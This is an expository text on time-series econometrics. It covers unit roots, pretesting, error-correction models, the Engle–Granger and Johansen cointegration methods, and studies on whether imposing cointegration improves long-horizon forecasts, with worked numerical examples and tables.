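One of Diebold's two forecasts from 1933 treated output as trend-stationary, meaning that it fluctuates around a fixed line. The other treated it as difference-stationary, meaning that its changes are stationary but its level has a unit root. Rudebusch's *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series* (1992) re-examined Nelson and Plosser's series and found that, for many of them, the two kinds of model imply very different levels of persistence for shocks.

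Suppose output has a trend value of 100 this year, the trend rises by 2 a year, and a recession has pushed actual output down to 95. In the trend-stationary model, 70% of any gap between output and its trend remains a year later, so the forecast h years ahead is 100 + 2h − 5 × 0.7ʰ. In the difference-stationary model, output is a random walk with a drift of 2 a year, so the forecast is 95 + 2h. The yearly shock has a standard deviation of 2 in both models, and the table's figures assume known coefficients.

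| Years ahead | Trend-stationary: forecast | Trend-stationary: 95% range | Difference-stationary: forecast | Difference-stationary: 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5 | 94.6 to 102.4 | 97 | 93.1 to 100.9 |
| 2 | 101.6 | 96.8 to 106.3 | 99 | 93.5 to 104.5 |
| 5 | 109.2 | 103.7 to 114.6 | 105 | 96.2 to 113.8 |
| 10 | 119.9 | 114.4 to 125.3 | 115 | 102.6 to 127.4 |
| 20 | 140.0 | 134.5 to 145.5 | 135 | 117.5 to 152.5 |

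The trend-stationary forecast has output growing by 3.5 next year, faster than the trend, as the economy recovers. After ten years output is almost back on trend. The difference-stationary forecast starts from the last value and adds the normal 2 a year, so the loss of 5 is permanent. As in the first worked example, the range around the difference-stationary forecast keeps widening, while the range around the trend-stationary forecast levels off, here at about 5.5 either side.

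If the series is persistent, choosing the wrong model does little harm at short horizons but a lot at long ones. If output is really a random walk with drift, the trend-stationary model's 95% range for year 10 will contain the outcome only about half the time. If output is really trend-stationary, the difference-stationary forecast treats today's gap from trend as permanent, and at long horizons its RMSE is 41% higher than the correct model's, as with the over-differenced ARIMA model.

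### Levels, differences or a test?

A forecaster with one trending series can always difference it, never difference it, or use a unit-root test to decide, a strategy called pretesting. Diebold and Kilian compared the three strategies in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* (1999), running 20,000 simulated trials for each case. They based the artificial series on postwar US output, with autoregressive coefficients from 0.5 to 1, samples of 25 to 1,000 observations, and forecast horizons of up to 100 periods.

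Differencing often gave better forecasts in small samples even when the series was trend-stationary, because least squares tends to underestimate the coefficient on the previous value. With 100 observations from a random walk with drift, a regression that includes a trend gives an average coefficient of about 0.90. A forecaster who used that estimate would expect two-thirds of a gap from the trend to close within ten periods, when none of it will. A few samples gave coefficients above 1, and the forecasts then diverged to absurd values. Differencing fixes the coefficient at 1 and avoids both problems. With large samples and coefficients clearly below 1, the model in levels was better, and its advantage grew with the horizon. When the true coefficient was 0.5, it was better throughout.

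Pretesting was about as accurate as routine differencing or better in almost every case, and often much better. For quarterly series of 80 to 200 observations, pretesting gave better forecasts than the model in levels when the true coefficient was 0.97 or higher, worse forecasts at 0.9, and equally good ones at 0.5. Diebold and Kilian recommend pretesting for virtually all trending macroeconomic series, because the estimated coefficients in quarterly data are typically above 0.97 and the bias suggests that the true ones are, if anything, higher.

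The tests' low power harms forecasts less than one might expect. When the coefficient is close to 1, the test seldom rejects a unit root, so the forecaster differences the series. Differencing often gives better forecasts in a short sample, even if the series has no unit root. The simulations used series with one lag and no breaks, which makes every method look better than it is. But James Stock and Mark Watson also found in 1998, using real macroeconomic data, that autoregressions chosen by pretests tended to forecast well.

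A vector autoregression (VAR) of several series in levels does not produce spurious regressions the way Granger and Newbold's equations did, because each equation includes the variable's own lags. If two random walks are unrelated, the coefficient on the variable's own lag can go to 1 and the coefficient on the other variable to 0, which leaves stationary residuals. Sims, Stock and Watson proved that least-squares estimates of a VAR in levels converge to the true coefficients whether or not the variables have unit roots (*Inference in Linear Time Series Models with Some Unit Roots*, 1990).

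Sims and colleagues also showed which tests remain reliable. In the two-lag equation above, b₂ alone is the coefficient on a lagged change, which is stationary even if the level is not. The usual test of whether b₂ is zero therefore works in large samples, as does the usual test of how many lags a VAR needs. The sum b₁ + b₂ is the coefficient on the level, and its estimate follows a Dickey–Fuller type of distribution. A Granger causality test checks whether the coefficients on all the lags of a variable are zero, which includes their sum. In Sims and colleagues' three-variable example, the usual cut-offs for that test are valid only if the variables are cointegrated.

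An economist who wants only forecasts therefore does not need to difference a VAR to get valid estimates. In small samples, however, least squares estimates of a VAR in levels are biased downward. This bias probably helps explain why Litterman's prior, centred on a coefficient of 1, improved forecasts so much.

Differencing the variables in a VAR removes information about their levels. Suppose unemployment usually returns to about 6% and a recession has raised it to 10%. A VAR in changes contains no information about the usual level, so once the short-run effects fade, its forecast stays near the level unemployment has reached. The model also omits relations between levels. Suppose households normally spend 90% of their income but spend 95% this year, with income at 100 and consumption at 95. If both normally grow by 2% a year, a VAR in changes forecasts income of about 102 and consumption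 of about 96.9 next year, and it keeps consumption at 95% of income in every later year.

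## How does an error-correction model use a long-run relation?

An error-correction model keeps the information about levels that differencing discards. Its equations explain changes, as in a VAR in changes, but at least one also includes last period's equilibrium error. This error is the amount by which the levels departed from their long-run relation. If households normally spend 90% of their income and spent 95% last year, the model forecasts that the share will move back towards 90%.

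British economists used equations of this kind for more than a decade without a statistical theory that justified them. Granger doubted that such a theory was possible, but he found one while trying to prove that it was not.

### Error correction in Britain

Bill Phillips, an economist at the London School of Economics (LSE), took the idea from control engineering in 1954. A controller measures how far a machine has strayed from its planned path and pushes it back in proportion. Castle and Hendry, in *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration*, describe how Denis Sargan, also at LSE, used a similar mechanism in 1964 to explain British wages. With wages and prices in logarithms, the equation has the form

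wage growth = constant + γ × inflation − λ × (last real wage − target real wage) + shock

The target can rise with productivity. If λ is 0.2 and real wages are 5% below target, wages grow 1 percentage point faster than they otherwise would. Bradford Smith combined levels and changes in one regression in 1926, but economists forgot his paper for decades.

An ordinary regression with lags already contains an error-correction term. Take this equation in logarithms:

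consumptionₜ = 0.5 × incomeₜ − 0.3 × incomeₜ₋₁ + 0.8 × consumptionₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Subtracting last quarter's consumption from both sides and regrouping gives

Δconsumptionₜ = 0.5 × Δincomeₜ − 0.2 × (consumptionₜ₋₁ − incomeₜ₋₁) + eₜ

where Δ is the change since last quarter. A permanent 1% rise in income raises consumption by 0.5% at once, by 0.6% after another quarter, by 0.68% after two, and eventually by the full 1%. An economist who regressed changes on changes alone would estimate the immediate effect at about 0.5 and learn nothing about the long-run effect.

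In 1978 James Davidson, David Hendry, Frank Srba and Stephen Yeo used this form to explain quarterly consumer spending in Britain. In their long-run relation, consumption was proportional to income. Klein had pointed out in 1953 that several ratios, including consumption to income and capital to output, stay fairly steady even though the variables trend. Hendry, who spent 1975–76 at Yale and Berkeley, recalls in Ericsson's *The ET Interview* that Sargan's paper was almost unknown in the United States. Someone called him a "data miner" when he presented an early version of the consumption equation at Yale.

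### What Granger doubted

The dispute started in November 1975 at a conference that Sims organised in Minnesota. Granger and Newbold presented their work on spurious regressions and recommended differencing. Hendry answered that adding lags removed the problem and kept the long-run information. Hendry remembers Granger replying that it was invalid to add levels to an equation that explains changes (panel discussion in Ericsson and Martinez, 2026, *Unit Roots and Cointegration*).

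The objection was reasonable. The change in consumption stays near a fixed average, while the level of income wanders without limit. If income were the only level on the right-hand side of the equation, with a nonzero coefficient, the predicted change in consumption would wander too, unlike the actual change. Levels can therefore appear only in a combination that does not wander, and Granger believed that two I(1) series could not form one.

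*Clive Granger* (Hendry and Teräsvirta, 2013) reports that Granger set out to prove Hendry wrong and ended up proving him right. In 1981 Granger published the condition for the error-correction equation to balance, which is that some linear combination of the lagged levels must be stationary. Most of this story comes from Hendry, who turned out to be right, but Granger's *Autobiography* (2010) also describes the discovery as a direct result of talking with a scholar from another university.

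Granger was also right to suspect that tests for a long-run relation usually need stricter cut-offs. Hendry and Grayham Mizon had simulated regressions on series with unit roots and found that the usual tests worked almost normally, but this was because they had accidentally chosen a constant that made their artificial series grow quickly.

### Cointegration

Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, joined the two lines of work. Series are cointegrated if each is I(1) and some linear combination of them is stationary. The equilibrium error is that combination's deviation from its mean. It crosses zero often, whereas any other combination of the series can stay on one side for very long periods. A set of n series can have up to n − 1 separate cointegrating relations.

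Granger had proved the main result, now known as the Granger representation theorem, in an unpublished paper of 1983. Cointegrated series always have an error-correction form. The converse also holds: if an error-correction model generates a set of I(1) series, they are cointegrated. For a VAR with p lags, the form is

Δyₜ = c + αβ′yₜ₋₁ + Γ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + Γₚ₋₁Δyₜ₋ₚ₊₁ + uₜ

Here yₜ is the list of n variables. The term β′yₜ₋₁ gives the r equilibrium errors (plus a constant that c can absorb), and α gives the speed at which each variable responds to each error. The long-run matrix αβ′, which economists often write as Π, equals A₁ + … + Aₚ − I, where the A matrices are the VAR's coefficients and I is the identity matrix.

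### A gap of 4%

Suppose the logarithms of consumption and income follow a VAR(1), with consumption rescaled so that the two are equal when households spend the normal 90% of income:

consumptionₜ = 0.75 × consumptionₜ₋₁ + 0.25 × incomeₜ₋₁ + u₁ₜ

incomeₜ = incomeₜ₋₁ + u₂ₜ

Subtracting each variable's last value from both sides gives

Δconsumptionₜ = −0.25 × (consumptionₜ₋₁ − incomeₜ₋₁) + u₁ₜ

Δincomeₜ = u₂ₜ

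The rows of Π are (−0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0). The second row adds nothing to the first, so the matrix has rank one. It splits into a column of adjustment speeds, α = (−0.25, 0), and a row that holds the long-run relation, β′ = (1, −1). Subtracting the income equation from the consumption equation shows how the gap behaves:

gapₜ = 0.75 × gapₜ₋₁ + u₁ₜ − u₂ₜ

The gap between consumption and its normal level given income follows a stationary autoregression, although consumption and income are both I(1). If consumption is now 4% above that level, the forecast gap is 3% next quarter, then 2.25%, then 1.69%. The table shows the implied level of consumption if income is 100.

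| Quarters ahead | Forecast gap | Consumption, with error correction | Consumption, without the error-correction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known) | 4.00% | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| 1 | 3.00% | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| 2 | 2.25% | 92.0 | 93.7 |
| 3 | 1.69% | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| 8 | 0.40% | 90.4 | 93.7 |

Only consumption adjusts here, because income's adjustment speed is zero. With speeds of −0.15 for consumption and 0.10 for income, the gap would close at the same rate, but consumption would end 2.4% lower and income 1.6% higher. The long-run relation alone therefore does not determine the forecast of either variable. When consumption is high relative to income, spending may be about to fall, or households may correctly expect their incomes to rise.

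The effect of a consumption shock u₁ dies away completely. An income shock u₂ permanently raises income by its full size, and consumption closes 25% of the remaining gap each quarter until it has risen as much. Because only income shocks have permanent effects, the two series share a single random walk, which cancels when one series is subtracted from the other. Granger started his original proof from these permanent effects and worked back to the error-correction form.

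The rank of Π separates the cases that a forecaster with several series might face.

| VAR(1) coefficients, by row | Π, by row | Rank | Behaviour of the two series |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0 | Both I(1), not cointegrated; a model in changes loses nothing |
| (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1) | (−0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0) | 1 | Both I(1), cointegrated |
| (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 0.9) | (−0.25, 0.25) and (0, −0.1) | 2 | Both stationary |

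With rank one, a VAR in changes omits the gap from the long-run relation, which helps to predict those changes. A VAR in levels includes this information but estimates four coefficients, whereas the error-correction form needs only two adjustment speeds once the relation is known. Engle and Granger therefore expected that imposing the relation would improve forecasts several steps ahead. Cointegration also implies Granger causality in at least one direction, because the gap would not close if neither variable responded to it.

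### The Engle–Granger procedure

Engle and Granger proposed a way to estimate such a model with nothing but least squares.

1. Test each series for a unit root, and check that its changes are stationary.
2. Regress the level of one series on the level of the other, with a constant. The slope estimates the long-run relation, and the residuals estimate the equilibrium errors.
3. Run a Dickey–Fuller test on the residuals. If it rejects a unit root, the series are cointegrated.
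4. Regress the change in each variable on the last residual and on lagged changes. The coefficients on the residual are the adjustment speeds.

The second step is the regression in levels that Granger and Newbold had warned against in 1974. It works with cointegrated series because every wrong slope leaves some of the random walk in the residuals. In the example, a slope of 0.9 instead of 1 leaves a tenth of income in the residuals. The variance of that tenth equals the variance of one quarter's income shock after 100 quarters and ten times that after 1,000. Least squares minimizes the squared residuals, so its estimate moves closer to the true slope as the sample grows. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to the sample size rather than to its square root, which is fast enough that, in large samples, the adjustment speeds are estimated as precisely as if the true slope were known.

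The usual t-statistic on the slope is still meaningless. The test in the third step also needs its own cut-offs, because least squares chooses the slope that makes the residuals look as stationary as possible. With the ordinary Dickey–Fuller cut-off of −2.86, the test would find cointegration too often. Engle and Granger simulated 10,000 samples of 100 observations on two series and calculated 5% cut-offs of −3.37 for the simple test and −3.17 for the version with four lagged changes.

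Engle and Granger applied their procedure to quarterly US data for 1947–81 on income per head and consumption of nondurable goods. Regressing consumption on income gave a slope of 0.23. The augmented Dickey-Fuller test on the residuals gave −3.1, just short of the critical value. Dropping the lagged changes, which were not significant, gave −4.3, well beyond it. In the final equation, 14% of any excess consumption disappeared in the next quarter (t = −2.2). That equation had three coefficients and, after adjusting for their number, fitted slightly better than a regression with eight lagged changes and both lagged levels. Income did not respond clearly to the gap (t = −1.1), so consumption seems to have done most of the adjusting. The evidence for cointegration is fairly good, though its apparent strength depends on which version of the test is used.

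By contrast, Engle and Granger found no cointegration between wages and prices, either over the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s together or in any one of those decades. This does not contradict Sargan's model, in which the real wage could follow productivity. A test on wages and prices alone would miss a long-run relation that also requires productivity, and Engle and Granger noted that adding productivity might change the result.

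### Where the two-step procedure misleads

To estimate the long-run relation, the economist has to choose which variable goes on the left of the regression. The two possible regressions give the same relation only if the fit is perfect, because the product of their slopes equals R². For US consumption and income, R² was 0.99 and the choice hardly mattered. Engle and Granger also regressed the long-term interest rate on the short-term rate and got a slope of 0.785 with an R² of 0.866. The reverse regression implies a slope of about 0.91 for the same relation. Their version of the efficient-market theory implied a slope of 1, so the choice of left-hand variable changes how well the theory seems to fit. The choice can also change the test result. For the broad money supply M2 and gross national product, the statistic was −3.23 with money on the left, which passed the −3.17 cut-off, and −3.13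 with output on the left, which did not.

In short samples, a static regression can give a badly biased estimate of the long-run slope even when the series are cointegrated. In the example, consumption lags behind income, so it is usually below its long-run level when income has recently risen. The static regression omits this lag, so part of it shows up as a weaker long-run effect. If the shocks have equal variance and the true slope is 1, the estimated slope averages about 0.8 with 100 observations and about 0.95 with 400. Estimating the long-run relation and the lags together reduces this bias.

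The tests also fail to detect many true relations. Engle and Granger simulated pairs of cointegrated series in which the gap shrank by 20% a period. With 100 observations, the simple test detected cointegration in 59% of samples, and adding four unnecessary lags reduced this to 31%. When the gap shrank by only 10% a period, the detection rates were 15% without the lags and 11% with them. Engle and Granger still recommended the augmented test, which includes the lags, mainly because its cut-off barely changed between the two kinds of data they simulated.

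With three or more series, a single regression can find at most one long-run relation. If there are two, the regression returns some mixture of them, and the economist cannot tell this from the output.

### Johansen's rank test

Søren Johansen, a Danish statistician, approached the problem through the rank of Π. His method treats all the variables alike and estimates the number of relations together with their coefficients. He began the work after the economist Katarina Juselius wrote to him about one of Granger's papers. The method was a form of reduced-rank regression, which Theodore Anderson had worked out in the 1940s, but Johansen added the theory for I(1) data.

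The procedure has five steps.

1. Fit a VAR in levels, with enough lags to leave no correlation over time in the residuals.
2. Regress the current changes on the lagged changes and the constant, and regress the lagged levels on the same variables. Keep both sets of residuals, which are the changes and levels with the short-run dynamics removed.
3. Find the combination of levels that has the highest correlation with some combination of changes, and call the squared correlation λ₁. Find the next highest among combinations uncorrelated with the first, λ₂, and continue to λₙ.
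4. Test whether there are at most r relations, using the trace statistic: −T × [ln(1 − λᵣ₊₁) + … + ln(1 − λₙ)], where T is the number of observations. Start with r = 0 and raise r by one after each rejection.
5. With r settled, use the first r combinations of levels as β′, and estimate α and the other coefficients by least squares.

The test works because the correlation between a wandering combination of levels and a stationary change shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Only a stationary combination can stay correlated with the changes, so the number of λs clearly above zero is the number of long-run relations. Castle and Hendry add that Johansen's λs have the advantage of always being real numbers between 0 and 1, whereas the roots of the VAR itself can be complex.

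In the consumption example, with uncorrelated shocks of equal variance, λ₁ tends to 0.22 and λ₂ to zero. Suppose the estimates from 100 observations are 0.22 and 0.01. The statistic for r = 0 is 25.9. If the model has an unrestricted constant, the 5% cut-off is about 15.4, so the economist rejects the hypothesis of no relation. The statistic for r = 1 is 1.0, below its cut-off of about 3.8, so the estimated rank is one. With only 50 observations, the same estimates would give 12.9 for r = 0, below the cut-off, and the economist would fail to detect the relation.

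### Choices that change the estimated rank

The cut-offs depend on how the model treats the constant and the trend. Johansen explained in the panel that a constant in the VAR normally gives the data a linear trend, and that a trend term gives them a quadratic one unless the economist confines it to the long-run relation. If theory rules out a trend in the data, as it might for interest rates, the economist confines the constant to the long-run relation, and the cut-off for r = 0 rises to about 20. With 70 observations, the λs above would give a statistic of 18.1. That would point to one relation if the constant were unrestricted, but to none if it were confined. The cut-offs for each case can only be found by simulation, and the first set took Johansen's group several weeks of computing.

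Small samples are a more serious problem for this test than for the two-step procedure, because the test estimates a whole VAR. With few observations, the large-sample cut-offs tend to be too low, so the test finds too many relations. Statisticians have developed corrected statistics and cut-offs from resampled data, but an economist with 30 annual observations and five variables should not put much trust in any of them. Too few lags also distort the test, and too many make it less likely to find a true relation.

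A series that is already stationary counts as a relation by itself. If an economist tests consumption, income and unemployment together, and unemployment is stationary, the test should find a rank of two, although only one relation links different variables. The economist can check this by testing whether one of the estimated relations contains unemployment alone.

When there are several long-run relations, the data alone do not determine which ones describe behaviour. If consumption is cointegrated with income, and income with wealth, then consumption is cointegrated with wealth, and any linear combination of these relations is stationary too. Choosing among them requires outside restrictions, as identifying structural equations does. A forecaster can ignore this problem because every choice gives the same product αβ′ and so the same forecasts.

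Many published applications ignored these points. Juselius said she had rejected many such papers as a referee, but similar ones were published anyway, and she thought they had damaged the method's reputation. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page on Granger's 2003 award nevertheless describes Johansen's methods as the ones that became standard. Economists who are unsure whether their variables are I(1) or stationary sometimes use the ARDL bounds test of 2001, which tests for a long-run relation in a single equation. It has one cut-off for each case and gives a clear answer if the statistic lies above or below both.

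### When structural equations are long-run relations

The original proofs for two- and three-stage least squares do not cover trending data, but Cheng Hsiao showed in 1997 that both methods remain consistent if the variables are I(1) and each structural equation is a cointegrating relation, meaning that its shock is stationary. The usual tests on the coefficients also remain valid in large samples. Structural modelers therefore still have to deal with identification and simultaneity, but unit roots in their data do not require new estimators.

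Haavelmo's two-equation system shows why. When investment varied as much as the consumption shock, the least-squares slope tended to 0.8 instead of 0.6. Suppose instead that investment is a random walk whose own shocks have the same variance as the consumption shock. In a sample of 100 observations, the variance of investment then averages about 17 times that of the consumption shock, and the earlier formula gives a slope of about 0.62. With 400 observations the slope is about 0.61. The bias shrinks because the trend in investment is much larger than the feedback from the shock.

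Ordinary least squares is still inferior to two-stage least squares here. The bias in its slope estimate is about as large as the random error, so the usual tests remain wrong however long the sample. If the equation also contains the current change in income, the least-squares estimate of that short-run coefficient (0.5 in the British example) also remains biased however long the sample, because changes do not trend. Two- and three-stage least squares correct both faults.

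Hsiao's result requires exogenous variables that contain the unit roots and are unrelated to the shocks. Johansen's model does not require any variable to be exogenous, and its variables wander because the system has fewer long-run relations than variables. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether an economist can defend the claim that investment, for example, does not respond to consumption. Forecasting with Hsiao's approach also still requires predicting the exogenous variables.

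### What error-correction models assume

An error-correction model assumes that the long-run relation stays constant, including its mean. If a change in banking rules raises the normal share of income that households spend from 90% to 94%, the model will count the higher share as an error and keep forecasting a fall back toward 90%. Juselius said that these models need fairly long periods of reasonably constant structure, and she doubted that the past fifty years had provided them. Some of the breaks in that period may have changed the number of long-run relations as well as their means. Hendry and others now prefer the name "equilibrium correction" because the model corrects departures from the old equilibrium whether or not it still applies.

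Forecasters also need the right orders of integration. Some series, such as the price level in periods of persistent inflation, may need differencing twice. A combination of two such series can still be I(1), and an equation that uses it as an equilibrium error has the fault Granger complained of in 1975. Castle and Hendry give an example from Hendry's own work. In 1983 Granger questioned whether the error-correction term in a British money demand equation was stationary. It turned out to be I(1), and became stationary only when combined with changes in some of the variables. The opposite mistake is to treat a stationary series as I(1). If income is stationary but very persistent, a model that makes this mistake will treat an income gain as permanent when it would slowly disappear.

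Finally, adjustment in the model is linear and symmetric. In the example, a quarter of the gap closes each period whether consumption is 4% too high or 4% too low, and whether the gap is 4% or 0.1%. Households may find it easier to spend a surplus than to cut back after overspending, and firms may ignore small deviations because adjusting is costly. If so, the estimated speed is an average of different true speeds. Granger later worked on both problems, and in some of his models correction starts only when the error passes a threshold.

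## Does a long-run relation improve forecasts?

Engle and Granger expected error correction to help most several steps ahead. In 1987 Engle and Byung Sam Yoo tested this with a simulation, described in the textbook chapter *Further Topics in the Analysis of Non-Stationary Time Series*. They generated 100 observations on two cointegrated series and forecast up to 20 periods ahead with an unrestricted VAR in levels and an error-correction model estimated by the two-step procedure. The VAR was more accurate up to five periods ahead. After that the error-correction model was more accurate, by a margin that grew with every step, and at 20 periods its mean squared error, summed over the two series, was about 40% lower.

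The result seemed natural because cointegration concerns the long run. Long-horizon forecasts from a cointegrated system satisfy the long-run relation exactly. Forecast uncertainty grows without limit for each series but stays bounded for the gap between them. As late as 1995, Stock wrote that imposing the relation could substantially improve long-horizon forecasts.

Christoffersen and Diebold (1998), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, showed that, by the usual measure of accuracy, the advantage of an error-correction model matters less as the forecast horizon grows. The advantage comes from using the current gap. In the earlier example, consumption was 4% above its normal level, so the model forecast that most of the 4% would disappear within two years. A forecast that ignored the gap would be about 4% too high on average at any long horizon. But uncertainty about income, and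 so about consumption, keeps growing with the horizon, and the 4% becomes small relative to the total forecast error.

### Why the gain fades

The proof compares two forecasters who both know the true coefficients. One uses the whole cointegrated system, while the other uses a correct ARIMA model for each series and ignores the relation between them.

1. The system forecaster's error comes only from shocks that happen after the forecast. Some of them have permanent effects, so the error variance eventually grows in proportion to the horizon h.
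2. The ARIMA forecaster's error is the system forecaster's error plus the difference between the two forecasts.
3. That difference depends only on shocks that have already happened, so it is uncorrelated with the system forecaster's error. At long horizons it settles down to a stationary quantity, and its variance stops changing with h.

At long horizons, the system's error variance is therefore roughly ah + b, and the ARIMA models' is ah + b + c, where c is the constant amount of variance added by ignoring the relation. Their ratio tends to 1 as h grows. The trace, the usual measure for several variables, is the sum of their mean squared errors, so the ratio of the traces also tends to 1.

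The third step requires the ARIMA models to have the right number of unit roots. If the forecaster treated a random walk as stationary, the forecasts would revert to a mean that the series doesn't have, and the difference would not settle down.

### Two series with one trend

Christoffersen and Diebold work through a system in which x is a random walk and y equals x plus noise:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

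Both shocks have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. The spread y − x is v, so the series are cointegrated. The best system forecast of both variables is the latest value of x, at every horizon h. Its error variance is h for x, and h + 1 for y because y also includes the noise v in the period being forecast.

The ARIMA forecast of x is the same. The changes in y are eₜ + vₜ − vₜ₋₁, which have a variance of 3 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of −1/3. An ARIMA(0,1,1) model has this autocorrelation if θ/(1 + θ²) = −1/3, which gives θ = −0.382. Its shocks have a variance of 3/(1 + 0.382²) = 2.618, and its error variance h periods ahead is

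[(1 − 0.382)² × (h − 1) + 1] × 2.618 = h + 1.618

| Horizon | y: error variance, system | y: error variance, ARIMA | Ratio of traces (x and y together) | Ratio of error variances for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.618 | 1.21 | 1.618 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.618 | 1.07 | 1.618 |
| 10 | 11 | 11.618 | 1.03 | 1.618 |
| 20 | 21 | 21.618 | 1.02 | 1.618 |
| 50 | 51 | 51.618 | 1.01 | 1.618 |

The ARIMA forecaster always loses 0.618 on y. This is a large loss one period ahead and a negligible one at 50.

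The last column differs from the others. Suppose x is now 100, y is 103, and last period's ARIMA forecast of y was 100. The system forecast is 100 for both variables. The ARIMA forecast is 100 for x and 0.618 × 103 + 0.382 × 100 = 101.9 for y, so the two ARIMA forecasts stay 1.9 apart at every horizon, although the expected spread is zero. The error in the ARIMA forecast of the spread has a finite variance, as the system's does, because the two series move together whatever model the forecaster uses, but its variance is 1.618 times as large.

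### Should accuracy measures reward a correct spread?

Christoffersen and Diebold concluded that the usual measure ignores how well forecasts maintain the long-run relation between the variables. They proposed adding the error variance of the spread to that of the change in x. In the example this gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the system and 1.618 + 1 = 2.618 for the ARIMA models, a ratio of 1.31 at every horizon. They also proved that whenever the variables are cointegrated, the system has a smaller sum than the ARIMA models at long horizons.

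Whether to use this measure depends on the forecast's purpose. A bank that borrows at short-term rates and lends at long-term rates earns the spread, so an error in forecasting the spread can cost it money. A finance ministry that only needs to forecast the level of output in five years does not need the measure. The measure also requires the economist to know the long-run relation in advance. Christoffersen and Diebold defend this requirement by noting that theory often supplies the relation, for example by implying that the logarithms of consumption and income move one for one.

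### Unit roots or the long-run relation?

The proof is consistent with Engle and Yoo's 40% because they made a different comparison. An error-correction model differs from a VAR in levels in two ways.

| Model for two cointegrated series | Imposes unit roots? | Uses the gap between the series? |
|---|---|---|
| VAR in levels | No | Yes, but estimates its effect without restrictions |
| VAR in differences | Yes, one too many | No |
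| Separate ARIMA models in differences | Yes | No |
| Error-correction model | Yes, the right number | Yes |

Engle and Yoo compared a VAR in levels with an error-correction model, which imposes both a unit root and the long-run relation, so their gain could have come from either or both. The unit root alone could explain it. Least squares estimates of a unit root are biased downward, so a VAR in levels forecasts that the series will return to a mean they do not have. The resulting error grows with the horizon, as Engle and Yoo's gain did.

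Christoffersen and Diebold checked this with 4,000 artificial samples of 100 observations from the system above. They assumed that the relation was known and estimated everything else. The VAR in levels did increasingly worse than the error-correction model as the horizon grew. The VAR in differences, which ignores the relation, did as well as the error-correction model at long horizons. The unit root therefore explains the long-horizon gain in this system. They got the same result with Engle and Yoo's own system.

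Clements and Hendry (1995), in *Forecasting in cointegrated systems*, had already found much of this pattern. They simulated two-variable systems with 13 sets of coefficients and compared a VAR in levels, a VAR in differences, and error-correction models estimated by the Engle–Granger and Johansen methods. In the case closest to Engle and Yoo's, the error-correction models forecast levels clearly more accurately than the VAR in levels at long horizons, especially in small samples. The VAR in differences was only slightly less accurate than the error-correction models.

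Clements and Hendry then rescored the same forecasts after converting them to stationary form, meaning the equilibrium error and the change in the common trend. The VAR in levels now did about as well as the error-correction models, and the VAR in differences did much worse than the other three. Scoring levels at long horizons therefore mostly measures whether the model has its unit roots right, while scoring the stationary combinations mostly measures whether it uses the long-run relation.

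With more variables, a forecaster can impose too many unit roots or too few. Lin and Tsay (1996), in *Co-integration constraint and forecasting*, simulated systems of four variables with two lags. They fitted models of all five possible ranks, from zero (a VAR in differences) to four (a VAR in levels), to 400 observations of each system and forecast up to 60 periods ahead over the next 100. When the true system had two long-run relations and two unit roots, the correct rank forecast best. Imposing one unit root too few did more damage than imposing one too many, which did little harm. At long horizons, even the VAR in differences, which imposes two unit roots too many, did about as well as the correct rank.

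Imposing unit roots on a stationary system made long-horizon forecasts worse, and each extra false root made them worse still. The damage depended on how persistent the series were. Allen and Fildes (2004) summarise this work in *Levels, Differences and ECMs* and report that imposing four unit roots mattered little when the largest roots were 0.99, but did matter when they were 0.95. After 60 periods, a gap that shrinks by 1% a period is still 55% of its original size, while one that shrinks by 5% has almost gone.

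None of this explains why Engle and Yoo's error-correction model did worse at short horizons, where the relation should help most. Their two-step estimate may be part of the reason, because a static regression can be badly biased in a sample of 100. Brandner and Kunst (1990), in *Forecasting vector autoregressions*, extended the experiment to Johansen's method and got slightly better forecasts than earlier procedures had.

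### Results on real data

With real data, unlike simulated data that are cointegrated by construction, an economist has to find the long-run relation and cannot be sure it will last. Hoffman and Rasche (1996), in *Assessing forecast performance in a cointegrated system*, used a system with three long-run relations: a money demand equation, a link between interest rates and inflation, and a stable difference between two interest rates. They compared its error-correction model with VARs in levels and in differences. The error-correction model improved only some forecasts, generally at longer horizons, and the size of the gain depended on whether they scored levels or changes.

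Hoffman and Rasche described this as consistent with Engle and Yoo's predictions, while Christoffersen and Diebold cite the same study as evidence that imposing cointegration adds little at long horizons. Allen and Fildes's count for six series in the study supports Christoffersen and Diebold. The error-correction model beat the VAR in levels on four of the six, but the VAR in differences beat the error-correction model on five, so the gain seems to come from imposing unit roots rather than cointegration. The count doesn't settle the argument, because most of the results Allen and Fildes collected are for one-step-ahead forecasts. Hoffman and Rasche wrote in *STLS/US-VECM 6.1* (1997) that Engle and Yoo's predictions were hard to verify in practice.

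Clements and Hendry's example with real data was the demand for money in Britain. By Allen and Fildes's count, the error-correction model beat the VAR in levels on both series, and it beat the VAR in differences on one and tied on the other. This is a good result for error correction, but two series are a very small sample.

Lin and Tsay's results on financial and macroeconomic data were mixed. The model in differences forecast better than the model in levels on six of the seven series that Allen and Fildes counted, but the model chosen by cointegration tests beat the differenced one on only three. Lin and Tsay suspected that some real-world series have roots close to but not equal to 1. Tests then wrongly indicate unit roots, and the resulting forecasts drift when they should slowly return to a mean.

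Allen and Fildes collected the published comparisons. The table covers cases in which researchers found or assumed at least one long-run relation, and counts the series on which each model had the lower out-of-sample RMSE.

| First model | Second model | First better | Second better | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR in levels | VAR in differences | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| VAR in levels | Model chosen by unit-root and cointegration tests | 21 | 21 | 1 |
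| VAR in differences | Error correction, relation from theory | 14 | 35 | 0 |
| VAR in differences | Model chosen by unit-root and cointegration tests | 15 | 20 | 1 |

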